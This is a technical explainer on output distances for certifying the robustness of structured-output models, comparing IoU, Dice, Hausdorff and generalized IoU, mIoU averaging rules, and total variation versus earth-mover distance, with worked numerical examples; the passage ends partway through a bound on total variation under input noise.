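# Choosing robustness metrics for structured outputs: total variation, intersection over union, earth-mover distance and perceptual distances

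## What it means for a structured output to change little

In machine learning, a model is robust if its output stays steady when its input changes slightly. Research on robustness began with classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return one label. In the early 2010s, the groups of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently found that an attacker can compute a change to the input, often too small to see, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, defines a classifier as ε-robust at an input x if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same label as x.

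Many models return more than a single label. A segmentation model returns a mask that assigns a class to every pixel, an object detector returns a set of boxes, an image generator returns a picture, and some models return a probability distribution over outcomes. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) treats sequences, graphs and images as structured outputs, whose quality depends on a loss chosen for the task. Such models are also fragile. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, list attacks that make speech recognisers transcribe any phrase the attacker likes and attacks that make reconstructed MRI scans miss tumours. They note that the goal of robustness for such outputs is not obvious.

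### Why an unchanged label does not carry over

The most literal translation requires the perturbed output to equal the clean one exactly. This is the zero-one loss, which *Polynomial-Time Exact MAP Inference on Discrete Models with Global Dependencies* (2019) ranks as the least informative option because it gives no partial credit. Suppose that a small change of input flips each of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 mask independently, with a probability of one in 100,000. The mask then stays intact only about 7% of the time, and the other 93% of cases count as failures, even though fewer than three pixels flip on average.

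Counting wrong pixels errs in the other direction. In a street scene of the same size, a pedestrian who covers 20 by 20 pixels takes up 400 pixels, or 0.15% of the image. If a perturbation deletes her from the mask and leaves everything else right, pixel accuracy (the share of pixels with the correct class) is still 99.85%. Her intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, is 0. If the mask instead keeps her but places her 10 pixels too far to the left, it mislabels 200 pixels where she stands and 200 where she does not. Pixel accuracy is again 99.85%, even though the difference between the two masks would matter a good deal to a driver.

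The example is artificial, but the imbalance behind it is common. *Just Drive* (2021), a study of segmentation for urban driving, observes that infrequent classes often matter most for human safety. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) report that background fills 74% of the validation pixels in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, so a model that labelled every pixel "background" would get 74% of them right. In two of their sample pictures, attacks erased small birds from the predicted mask entirely but left a large bird more intact.

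Some outputs can't be checked against a single correct answer. An image generator asked for a picture of a dog can return any of countless good pictures. In image reconstruction, where a scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, a true image exists, but the measurements may not be enough to identify it. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) points out that many problems of this type have no unique solution. For example, a toy scanner that records only the sum of two pixels gives the reading 4 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2). Predicted probabilities are hard to check because only outcomes can be observed, and one rainy day cannot confirm a forecast of 30%. In all of these cases, it is still possible to measure how far the model's output moved from its original value, once someone has chosen how to measure that distance.

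### The general definition

Let f be the model and d the output distance, a function that takes two outputs and returns a number. The model is robust at x, with input radius ε1 and output radius ε2, if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε1: d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε2.

Kumar and Goldstein state their guarantee in this form, and *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls the same condition standard robustness. Classification is a special case. If d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, and ε2 is below 1, the condition requires the label to stay the same. Applied to whole masks, the same d gives the exact-match rule, so what counts as a small change depends on the choice of d and ε2.

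The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limits under different norms can't be compared directly. Halmosi and colleagues allow an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, on pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by that much in a 512 by 512 colour image, which has 786,432 values, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 28. Kumar and Goldstein's experiment on a face detector goes up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image that large, a perturbation of 0.5 would shift each value by about a seventh of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale, though an attacker could also change a single value by half its range.

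An attack searches for an x′ within ε1 that does as much damage as possible, usually by following the gradient of some loss. A certificate is a proof, exact or with a stated probability, that no x′ within ε1 moves the output or the score beyond a bound. One way to get a certificate is to use the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which the output always changes by at most L times the change in the input. If L = 3, as for the function 3x, and the input moves by at most 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.3. In general, ε2 = L · ε1. Brau and colleagues show how this yields a guarantee for a classifier. If L = 1 in the ℓ2 norm and the top two scores are 2.4 and 1.0, dividing the gap of 1.4 by √2 gives a radius of about 0.99 within which the label cannot change.

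The Lipschitz constant applies to the scores rather than the label, because the label jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. The same holds for a mask, which is a grid of labels. Casadio and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz bound implies standard robustness with ε2 = L · ε1, but the converse fails, since a model's output may change abruptly under a tiny perturbation even if every change stays below ε2.

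The guarantees also depend on the properties of d. A metric is symmetric, is zero only for identical outputs, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly. The number of pixels on which two masks disagree is a metric. It obeys the triangle inequality because wherever a and c differ, b must differ from at least one of them.

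Several popular distances do not meet all the conditions for a metric. A pseudometric may be zero for outputs that are not identical. Kumar and Goldstein's example is the image total variation distance, which adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels in the difference of two images. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 makes this difference constant, so the distance is zero although the picture looks lighter. A measure such as "the share of a that b misses" is not symmetric. If a small box lies inside one of twice its area, the value is zero in one direction and one half in the other. Taking the larger of the two values, or their sum, restores symmetry. Squared differences violate the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the sum of the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, 1 + 1. They still satisfy a relaxed triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ γ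 · (d(a, b) + d(b, c)) with γ = 2, which is enough for many proofs but gives a looser bound.

### Stability and worst-case performance

The definition compares the perturbed output with the model's own clean output. Stability here means closeness between the two. It differs from worst-case performance, which Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define as the lowest score against the ground truth that any input within ε1 can cause. They also use stability because a model in use has no ground truth available, so its clean output is the only reference.

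High stability alone is easy to achieve. A function that returns the same output for every input satisfies the definition with ε2 = 0 at any input radius, but it is useless. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) faced the same problem in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They wanted a decision procedure that maps similar people to similar probability distributions over outcomes, but mapping everybody to the same distribution always meets that requirement. They therefore minimised a separate loss, with the distance condition as a constraint. A less extreme case is a segmentation model that misses the pedestrian on the clean image and under every perturbation. Its mask is perfectly stable, but its IoU with the pedestrian's true mask is always 0.

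The gap can be large in trained networks as well. Casadio and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on images of clothing and traffic signs, then tested them with a verifier, a program that proves or refutes such properties. Networks trained towards the Lipschitz condition met standard robustness on 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, but they kept the true class on top throughout the allowed region for only 34% and 4.5%. Where a network passed the first test and failed the second, either its clean prediction was already wrong or its output shifted by an amount within ε2 that still put another class on top. It therefore seems a mistake to report stability without some measure of correctness. Casadio and colleagues nevertheless prefer to train against the network's own output, because a loss that uses the true label mixes accuracy into a term meant only for robustness.

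Where d is a metric, the two quantities are tied together. Write y for the ground truth. The triangle inequality gives

d(f(x′), y) ≤ d(f(x), y) + d(f(x), f(x′)).

The error after the perturbation is at most the clean error plus the change. Suppose a face detector's box has a Jaccard distance (one minus IoU) of 0.15 from the true box, and a certificate limits the change to 0.20. The perturbed box is then at most 0.35 from the true box, so its IoU is at least 0.65. Under a relaxed inequality with γ = 2, the distance limit would double to 0.70 and the guaranteed IoU would fall to 0.30. The inequality also gives a lower bound on the new error. If the clean error is 0.15 and an attack moves the output by 0.60, the new error is at least 0.45. Stability is therefore a fair proxy for worst-case performance when the model is accurate, but becomes a poor one as the clean error grows.

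All of this assumes that y is the right answer for x′ as well as for x, which may be false in image reconstruction. *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* (2022) uses this fact to prove a trade-off between accuracy and stability. Take a reconstruction method that is accurate to within η on every image in some set, and perturb the measurement of an image x so that it becomes the exact measurement of another image x′ in the set. The method must return something within η of x′, which by the triangle inequality is at least ‖x′ − x‖ − η away from x. If the scanner shrinks some feature of the image a hundredfold, a change of 0.01 in the measurement can correspond to a change of 1 in the image. A method accurate to within 0.05 must then move its output by at least 0.9, so requiring ε2 = 0.1 would force the method to be less accurate.

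*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) reaches a related result for neural networks. In some problems, a network can attain lower errors than older methods that rely on the sparsity of natural images, but this makes it unstable, and larger gains make it more unstable. So the smallest possible ε2 is not always best. Whether an output change is too large depends on how much the input perturbation could legitimately mean.

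### Two questions about a budget

Massena and colleagues sort existing work on segmentation by which of two questions it tries to answer: how bad the score can get for a given adversarial budget ε1, or what budget it takes to push the score past a chosen threshold. They call the answer to the second question the generalized robustness radius. They find that most attacks and defences address the first question. An exception is ALMAProx, one of the attacks that Halmosi and colleagues use, which looks for the smallest perturbation that mislabels 99% of the pixels.

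For a single image, both answers can be read off one curve, the worst score plotted against the budget. Averages over a test set are harder to convert. If one image falls below the threshold at a budget of 0.1 and another at 0.9, the mean radius is 0.5, yet half the images have already failed at that budget. The threshold is also insensitive to any error that barely changes the score. With pixel accuracy as the score and 99% as the threshold, an attacker could delete six pedestrians of the size above, 2,400 pixels in all, without lowering the accuracy to the threshold.

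Exact answers to either question are out of reach in practice, as Massena and colleagues concede, so the evidence consists of bounds. A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. If it guarantees a pixel accuracy of at least 70%, no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can push accuracy below that. The true worst case may be much better, because the proof may be loose. Attack experiments give an upper bound. An attack that drives pixel accuracy down to 85% proves that the worst case is 85% or lower, and it produces a concrete failure that someone can inspect. A failed attack proves very little. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on published models with a reputation for robustness, and several of the models' scores fell to almost zero. Random noise is even weaker evidence. Casadio and colleagues found hardly any violations by random sampling, so they dropped it from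 their comparison.

Both kinds of bound take d, or the score, as given. Two other kinds of evidence help to judge whether d is a sensible choice. Mathematical analysis of the formula shows which changes d counts and which it ignores, as with the uniformly brightened picture. Such results hold for every model, but they do not show whether the ignored change matters to anybody. Researchers can test that directly by asking viewers which of two altered images is closer to an original, or asking doctors whether a reconstruction is fit for diagnosis, and then checking whether d gives the same ranking. The results hold for the viewers, images and kinds of damage in the study, and an attacker can look for other kinds of damage.

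## Overlap distances for boxes and segmentation masks

Pixel accuracy barely registered the missing pedestrian because the pixels around her far outnumbered her own. Overlap scores avoid this by leaving out every pixel that lies in neither mask. For a single class, a mask is the set of pixels with that label, and a box is the set of pixels inside it. For two such sets A and B,

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

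where A ∩ B holds the pixels that are in both sets, A ∪ B holds those in at least one, and the bars count pixels. The ratio is older than computer vision. According to Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, Paul Jaccard, after whom the Jaccard distance is named, introduced it in 1901 to measure the diversity of plant life.

Medical imaging more often uses the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which divides the shared area by the average area of the two masks. *Dice Semimetric Losses* (Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues, 2023) gives the conversion Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). When the pedestrian's 400-pixel mask slides 10 pixels to the left, the old and new masks share 200 pixels and cover 600 together, so IoU is 1/3 and Dice is 1/2.

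Dice always rises with IoU, so the two scores rank any two individual predictions in the same order. But their averages over several images can rank two models differently. Suppose one model has an IoU of 1.0 on one image and 0.2 on another, while a second model has 0.58 on both. The first model has the higher mean IoU (0.60 against 0.58), but the second has the higher mean Dice (0.73 against 0.67).

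### The triangle inequality

Write A △ B for the pixels that lie in exactly one of the two masks. As *Set-Difference Range Queries* (2013) sets out, the Jaccard distance and the Dice distance (one minus the Dice coefficient) have this count in common and differ only in what they divide it by:

Jaccard distance = |A △ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice distance = |A △ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The first distance obeys the triangle inequality. Bădică and Bădică adapt a short proof that Gilbert published in 1972, which for masks only requires counting pixels. Let C be a third mask, and let N be the number of pixels in at least one of the three masks.

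1. The Jaccard distance from A to B is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Putting N in place of the denominator can only shrink the fraction, so the distance is at most (N − |A ∩ B|) / N.
2. The same replacement makes the other two distances smaller, so they are at least |A △ C| / N and |C △ B| / N.
3. It is therefore enough to show that |A △ C| + |C △ B| ≥ N − |A ∩ B|. The right-hand side counts the pixels that are not in both A and B. If such a pixel is in exactly one of them, C differs from either A or B at that pixel, so it counts once on the left. If it is in neither, it must be in C, and it counts twice.

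The triangle inequality still holds if some pixels weigh more than others. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, proves this for any non-negative weights, such as counting each pedestrian pixel ten times. He also shows that capping the total breaks the inequality. If areas above 100 pixels count as 100, two non-overlapping 100-pixel masks are at distance 1 from each other, but each is at distance 0 from their union.

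A much simpler example shows that Dice distance violates the triangle inequality. Suppose the masks are {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, where the numbers are pixels. The Dice distance from {1} to {2} is 1. The distance from either of them to {1, 2} is 1/3, since one pixel differs and the mask sizes add up to three. The two steps through {1, 2} therefore add up to 2/3, which is less than the direct distance. Under the Jaccard distance, each step is 1/2, so the total equals the direct distance of 1.

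The example shows that a relaxed triangle inequality for Dice needs a constant γ of at least 3/2. Wang and colleagues proved that about 1.62 is enough and left the best value open. In *Interpolating between the Jaccard distance and an analogue of the normalized information distance*, Kjos-Hanssen (2021) quotes a formula by Gragera and Suppakitpaisarn that gives exactly 3/2.

Converting Dice distances to Jaccard distances, adding them, and converting the sum back gives a bound on the Dice error that is never looser than the relaxed inequality with γ = 3/2. Suppose a clean mask has a Dice distance of 0.10 from the truth, and a perturbation moves it by another 0.10. The relaxed inequality bounds the new error at 0.30. The corresponding Jaccard distances are 0.18 each and sum to 0.36, which converts back to a Dice bound of 0.22.

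Dice and IoU are Tversky scores, which separately weight the pixels found only in A and those found only in B. Unequal weights can penalise a missed tumour pixel more than a false one, but they make the distance asymmetric. Kjos-Hanssen shows that one minus a Tversky score is a metric only if the two weights are equal and at least 1. One minus IoU is a metric because both weights are 1, but one minus Dice is not, because both of its weights are 1/2.

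Many segmentation models output a probability for each pixel before assigning it a class. For these soft masks, Kosub's theorem covers a version of the Jaccard distance equal to 1 minus the sum of the pixelwise minima divided by the sum of the pixelwise maxima. The soft Dice loss, a popular alternative, can give identical soft masks a nonzero distance. Wang and colleagues point out that when the true value is 0.5, the loss is lowest for a prediction of 1. For a one-pixel mask, the loss is 1/2 if the prediction is also 0.5, but 1/3 if it is 1. This makes the soft Dice loss a poor choice of d for comparing soft outputs, even if it is useful for training.

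### What overlap counts

If a box of width w shifts sideways by s pixels, with s no larger than w, its IoU with the original is (w − s) / (w + s). A one-pixel shift gives a 10 by 10 box an IoU of 90/110 = 0.818 and a 100 by 100 box an IoU of 9,900/10,100 = 0.980. An IoU threshold of 0.5 allows any box to move sideways by up to a third of its width, which is about 3 pixels for the small box and 33 for the large one.

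Whether a tolerance relative to object size is reasonable depends on how the image was taken. In a street scene, a pedestrian twice as far away is half as wide in the image, and each pixel spans twice as many centimetres at her distance, so a shift by a third of her width is the same physical error at either distance. In a medical scan, every pixel usually spans the same number of millimetres, so this argument for a relative tolerance doesn't apply.

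IoU does not depend on where in the mask the errors occur. A 100-pixel mask that loses 10 pixels has an IoU of 0.9 whether the missing pixels are along one edge, in a hole in the middle or scattered. Predicting too little and predicting too much can also give the same score. A prediction that covers half of the object has an IoU of 0.5, as does one that covers all of it plus an equal area of background.

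Two boxes that don't overlap have a Jaccard distance of 1, whether they are one pixel or a thousand pixels apart. Once an attacker has pushed a box off its object, pushing it further doesn't increase the Jaccard distance.

Disagreement between human annotators can help in choosing a sensible output radius ε2. Wang and colleagues compared the outlines that several raters drew on medical images with the majority vote. The average Dice score was 97.4% for kidneys but 68.7% for one brain tumour task. A perturbation that changes a mask by a Dice distance of 0.10 is therefore well within the raters' disagreement on those tumours but well outside it on kidneys.

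### Empty masks

If both masks are empty, IoU is 0/0. Kosub sets it to 1, so that two empty masks, being identical, are at distance 0. If only one mask is empty, the formula gives an IoU of 0. Kjos-Hanssen proves that the Jaccard distance is a metric with these values.

Under this convention, however, adding one stray pixel to an empty prediction lowers the IoU from 1 to 0 on a scan without a tumour. One remedy is to add a constant γ0 to both the numerator and the denominator. With γ0 = 100, the stray pixel lowers the score only to 100/101 = 0.990, and the triangle inequality still holds by Kosub's theorem. The constant also makes the score more lenient towards errors on small objects, since a model that misses a 100-pixel tumour completely now scores 100/200 = 0.5.

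### Distances that use position and outline

The Hausdorff distance between masks A and B is the largest distance from any pixel in either mask to the nearest pixel of the other. It is measured in pixels, or in millimetres if the image scale is known. It is a metric on non-empty masks. The triangle inequality holds because, for any third mask C, one can step from any pixel of A to the nearest pixel of C and then to the nearest pixel of B, and the total length of the two steps is at most the sum of the Hausdorff distances from A to C and from C to B. If an attack erases an object entirely, the distance is undefined because there is no nearest pixel. Setting it to the length of the image diagonal in that case preserves the triangle inequality.

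The Hausdorff distance between two masks depends only on the pixel farthest from the other mask. Suppose a 100 by 100 mask gains one stray pixel, 200 pixels to the right of its edge. IoU falls only to 10,000/10,001 ≈ 0.9999, while the Hausdorff distance rises from 0 to 200. If a detector then draws a box around the whole mask, the box grows to 300 by 100 and its IoU with the old box is 1/3. Whether the stray pixel matters therefore depends on how the mask is used.

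A common compromise is to replace the maximum nearest-pixel distance with the 95th percentile, but the result can violate the triangle inequality. Let A be a 1,000-pixel mask, let B be A plus 40 stray pixels far away, and let C be B plus 40 more pixels far from both groups. Fewer than 5% of B's pixels lie outside A, and fewer than 5% of C's lie outside B, so the distances from A to B and from B to C are both 0. More than 7% of C's pixels lie outside A, so the distance from A to C is large. Even the relaxed inequality d(A, C) ≤ γ(d(A, B) + d(B, C)) fails for every constant γ, because its right side is 0.

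The average surface distance measures how far each outline pixel of both masks is from the other mask's outline, then averages the results. The stray pixel above raises it to only 0.25. Like Dice, it violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a metric. For example, take three outlines on a line, one with a pixel at position 0, one with a pixel at position 10, and one with a pixel at each position. The distance between the first two is 10, but their distances to the third are about 3.3 each, which add up to only 6.7. *Metrics Based on Average Distance Between Sets* (2011) constructs set distances that use averages and do satisfy the triangle inequality.

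Boundary IoU keeps only the pixels of each mask that lie within a fixed distance of that mask's outline, and computes the IoU of the two resulting bands. With a band two pixels wide, shifting a box by one pixel gives exactly 0.6 whether the box is 10 by 10 or 100 by 100, so the tolerance doesn't grow with the object as it does for ordinary IoU. One minus boundary IoU is a Jaccard distance between bands, so it obeys the triangle inequality, but it is only a pseudometric because different masks can have the same band. For example, a solid 100 by 100 square and a hollow frame of the same outer size, two pixels thick, have a boundary IoU of 1, although their ordinary IoU is 0.078. One minus the lower of the two scores is a metric, which separates such pairs.

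Generalized IoU addresses the problem of boxes that do not overlap. It draws the smallest box that encloses both and subtracts the share of that box which neither of them fills:

GIoU(A, B) = IoU(A, B) − |E \ (A ∪ B)| / |E|,

where E is the enclosing box and E \ (A ∪ B) is its unfilled part. Two 10 by 10 boxes side by side with a one-pixel gap score −10/210 = −0.048, and with a gap of 1,000 pixels they score −0.980. One minus GIoU is a metric on boxes, with values between 0 and 2. It adds nothing when one box contains the other, because the unfilled part is then empty. A 10 by 10 box inside a 100 by 100 box scores 0.01 wherever it lies, whereas the Hausdorff distance is about 64 pixels if the small box is in the centre and 127 if it is in a corner.

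| Change | IoU | Boundary IoU (2-pixel band) | Generalized IoU | Hausdorff distance | Average surface distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 box shifts by 1 pixel | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.818 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 by 100 box shifts by 1 pixel | 0.980 | 0.600 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two 10 by 10 boxes, 1-pixel gap | 0 | 0 | −0.048 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Two 10 by 10 boxes, 1,000-pixel gap | 0 | 0 | −0.980 | 1,010 | 1,005.5 |
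| 100 by 100 mask gains a stray pixel 200 pixels away | 0.9999 | 0.999 | boxes only | 200 | 0.25 |
| Kind of distance (one minus the score for the first three) | metric | pseudometric | metric on boxes | metric on non-empty masks | not a metric |

### Several objects

A detector returns a set of boxes in no meaningful order, so to compare two outputs we must decide which box corresponds to which. The simplest method is to greedily pair the two boxes with the highest IoU, remove them, and repeat. This can produce a poor matching when boxes are crowded. Suppose all boxes are 12 pixels wide and span the same rows, the clean boxes start at columns 4 and 11, and the perturbed boxes start at columns 0 and 7. The greedy method pairs 4 with 7, for an IoU of 0.6, and is left with 11 and 0, which barely overlap. The total Jaccard distance is 1.36. Pairing 4 with 0 and 11 with 7 gives an IoU of 0.5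 for each pair and a total distance of 1.0.

An assignment that minimises the total distance avoids this problem. If the outputs have different numbers of boxes, each leftover box can be paired with an empty placeholder at distance 1, following the convention for empty sets. The minimum total is then a metric on sets of boxes. The triangle inequality holds because a matching from the first output to the second can be combined with one from the second to the third, and the total distance of the combined matching is at most the sum of the two totals. Many detection scores instead count a pair as a match only above an IoU threshold such as 0.5. A box whose IoU falls from 0.51 to 0.49 then changes from a correct detection to both a miss and a false alarm.

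When a segmentation separates individual objects rather than classes, two outputs can be compared without matching their objects to each other. *Pointwise Metrics for Clustering Evaluation* (2024) treats the general case of items divided into groups. For each item, it computes the Jaccard distance between the groups that contain the item in the two outputs, then averages over the items. The paper proves that the result is a metric. If a perturbation merges two adjacent pedestrians of 200 pixels each into one object, each of their pixels moves from a group of 200 to a group of 400, a distance of 0.5. The IoU of the "pedestrian" class mask is still 1 because that mask has not changed.

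### Averages over classes and images

With several classes, the usual summary is mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the per-class IoU scores. It needs a rule for classes that appear in neither mask, and the choice of rule can affect the score more than the model's errors do. For example, PASCAL VOC has 20 object classes plus background. Suppose an image contains one bird, and the model misses it but scores 0.98 on the background. The mean is 0.95 if the 19 absent classes count as 1, and 0.49 if they are left out of the average.

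The two rules also penalize false alarms differently. If the model's only mistake is labeling one background pixel "cat", the mean falls from 1 to about 0.95 under the first rule and to about 0.67 under the second, because "cat" now enters the average with an IoU of 0. Both rules give a metric between masks, which follows from results in Kjos-Hanssen's paper. Averaging only over the classes in the reference mask does not give a metric, because swapping the two masks can change the result.

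A test set of N images adds another choice. For class c in image n, let TP be the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. Halmosi and colleagues distinguish two averages over C classes:

class-wise mIoU = (1/C) Σ_c [ Σ_n TP_cn / Σ_n (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

image-wise mIoU = (1/(N·C)) Σ_n Σ_c [ TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn) ]

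Dataset-level IoU pools the pixels of the whole test set before dividing, while per-image IoU divides within each image and then averages. Consider two 512 by 512 images with the classes "bird" and "background". The first image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels, which the model segments perfectly. The second contains a bird of 100 pixels, which the model misses.

| | Bird | Background | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
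| Class-wise | 10,000 / 10,100 = 0.990 | 0.9998 | 0.995 |
| Image-wise | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.500 | 0.9998 | 0.750 |

If the model instead finds the small bird and misses the large one, the class-wise mean drops to 0.495, while the image-wise mean barely changes, at 0.740. Halmosi and colleagues therefore propose reporting the image-wise mean as well, and they found large gaps between the two means in some adversarially trained models.

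Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) note in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that class-wise mIoU is the more common choice. It is awkward for robustness because it depends on all the test images together, so an attacker cannot minimise it one image at a time. Croce and colleagues get around this by using an upper bound on the IoU of a class, which is the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly. That share is a sum over images in which every correct pixel has the same weight. In the example there are 10,100 bird pixels, so the small bird contributes less than 1% of the class total, and an attacker who minimises this bound has little reason to erase it.

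The image-wise average has the opposite weakness, since an object of a few pixels can count as much as one that fills the frame. Shifting a 3 by 3 object one pixel sideways halves its IoU, and an annotator's outline could easily be off by that much.

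## Total variation and earth-mover distance between distributions

Two boxes that don't overlap have a Jaccard distance of 1 however far apart they are. Statistical total variation (TV) has a similar limitation when the output is a probability distribution, such as a weather forecast or the range of pictures that an image generator can draw for one prompt. It measures how much probability two distributions place differently but ignores how far apart the outcomes are. The earth-mover distance, also known as the Wasserstein-1 distance or W1, accounts for both. The image total variation distance between two pictures is a different measure with the same name.

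Suppose a model gives the forecast P for tomorrow's rain, and two different perturbations of its input turn P into Q or R.

| | Dry (0 mm) | Light rain (5 mm) | Heavy rain (50 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean forecast P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Perturbed forecast Q | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Perturbed forecast R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

### Three definitions of total variation

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, compare ten ways of measuring the distance between distributions. They give several equivalent definitions of TV, including these three:

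1. The largest gap for any event, max |P(A) − Q(A)|, where an event A is any set of outcomes. Between P and Q, the event "heavy rain" has the largest gap, 0.1.
2. Half the summed differences, ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. Here this is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.
3. The least possible probability of disagreement, min Pr(X ≠ Y), over all couplings. A coupling is a way of drawing X from P and Y from Q together, with any dependence between the two.

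The first two definitions agree because the probability that some outcomes lose from P to Q equals the probability that others gain, so each total is half the sum of the absolute differences. The event with the largest gap consists of all the outcomes that lose probability, so its gap is the total loss. For the third definition, X and Y differ whenever X lands in A and Y does not, so Pr(X ≠ Y) is at least P(A) − Q(A) for every event A. A coupling that leaves as much probability in place as possible attains the largest of these bounds. In the example, it leaves 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9 in place, so X and Y differ with probability 0.1.

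A TV of 0.1 means that no event's probability changes by more than 0.1, whether the event is "heavy rain", "any rain" or one that nobody checked. TV also limits changes in averages. If a quantity always lies between 0 and M, its average changes by at most M times the TV. For example, if flood damage can't exceed €1 million, a TV of 0.1 limits the change in expected damage to €100,000. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors define TV as twice this value, so a published TV of 0.2 may be 0.1 by the definition used here.

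### Earth-mover distance as a transport cost

W1 needs a ground distance d, which gives the distance between any two outcomes. For the forecasts, a natural choice is the difference in millimetres of rain. W1 is then the lowest average distance that any coupling achieves:

W1(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)].

The earth-mover distance gets its name from picturing P as piles of earth to be rearranged into Q. The work required is the amount moved times the distance. Turning P into Q moves 0.1 of the probability from 0 to 50 mm, so W1 is 5 mm. Turning P into R moves the same amount from 0 to 5 mm, so W1 is 0.5 mm. TV is 0.1 in both cases. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses TV for categorical outputs and the earth-mover distance for numerical outputs, where the size of the difference matters.

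An equivalent definition, the dual form, involves functions instead of couplings. Call a function h 1-Lipschitz if |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all outcomes x and y. Then

W1(P, Q) = max |E h(X) − E h(Y)| over all 1-Lipschitz functions h.

The right side cannot be larger than the left because, under any coupling, h(X) and h(Y) differ by at most d(X, Y), so their averages differ by at most the average distance. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem shows that the two sides are equal. In the example, the rainfall itself is a suitable h. Its average is 6.5 mm under P and 11.5 mm under Q, a difference of 5 mm.

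W1 therefore limits the change in every average whose underlying quantity varies gradually. If each extra millimetre of rain adds at most €200 of damage, expected damage rises by at most €1,000 under Q and €100 under R. W1 does not limit changes in the probability of an event in this way, because an event switches abruptly from "no" to "yes". If the model shifts its heavy-rain outcome from 50 mm to 49.9 mm, W1 is 0.01 mm, but the probability of at least 50 mm of rain falls from 0.1 to 0.

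Allowing a margin δ restores a weaker guarantee. Under the best coupling, X and Y differ by more than δ with probability at most W1/δ, since otherwise their average distance would exceed W1. With W1 = 0.01 mm and δ = 0.1 mm, that probability is at most 0.1. The probability of at least 50 mm under one forecast can then exceed the probability of at least 49.9 mm under the other by at most 0.1.

### How far the two distances can disagree

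A distribution that always returns 0 and one that always returns 0.01 have no outcome in common, so the TV between them is 1, its maximum, while W1 is 0.01. Gibbs and Su note that TV between a discrete and a continuous distribution is always 1, so rounding a continuous output to three decimals also gives a TV of 1, even though no value moves by more than 0.0005.

TV can also be small when W1 is large. If a perturbation moves 1% of the probability by 1,000 units, TV is 0.01 and W1 is 10. In an example that Gibbs and Su take from the literature, a distribution puts probability 1/n on the number n and the rest on 0. As n grows, its TV from a point mass at 0 shrinks towards zero, but W1 remains 1 because a probability of 1/n has to move a distance of n.

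On a finite set of outcomes, neither distance can run away from the other completely. Let d_min be the smallest distance between two different outcomes and D the largest, known as the diameter. Gibbs and Su prove that

d_min · TV ≤ W1 ≤ D · TV.

The proof uses the coupling definitions. If X = Y, then d(X, Y) = 0. If X ≠ Y, then d(X, Y) lies between d_min and D. Taking averages shows that, for any coupling,

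d_min · Pr(X ≠ Y) ≤ E[d(X, Y)] ≤ D · Pr(X ≠ Y).

The lower bound follows from applying the left inequality to the coupling with the lowest average distance, because that distance is W1 and the coupling's probability of disagreement is at least TV. The upper bound follows from applying the right inequality to the coupling with the lowest probability of disagreement, because that probability is TV and the coupling's average distance is at least W1.

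In the rain example, d_min is 5 mm and D is 50 mm. With a TV of 0.1, W1 is between 0.5 and 5 mm, and R and Q attain these two bounds. For distributions over star ratings from 1 to 5, W1 is between one and four times TV, so it matters little which a researcher reports. The bounds are much looser for distributions over images, because two different 512 by 512 colour images with values from 0 to 255 can be anywhere from 1 to about 226,000 apart in the ℓ2 norm. For continuous outputs with a finite diameter, the upper bound holds but the lower bound falls to zero, because different outcomes can be arbitrarily close.

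### Noise at the input bounds total variation

It is possible to guarantee a small TV for any model whatsoever by adding random noise to its input. Let f be the model, and let the user add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value before running it. Even if f is deterministic, the output is now random and has a distribution F(x). If x and x′ are ε1 apart in the ℓ2 norm, then

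TV(F(x), F(x′)) ≤ 2Φ(ε1/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

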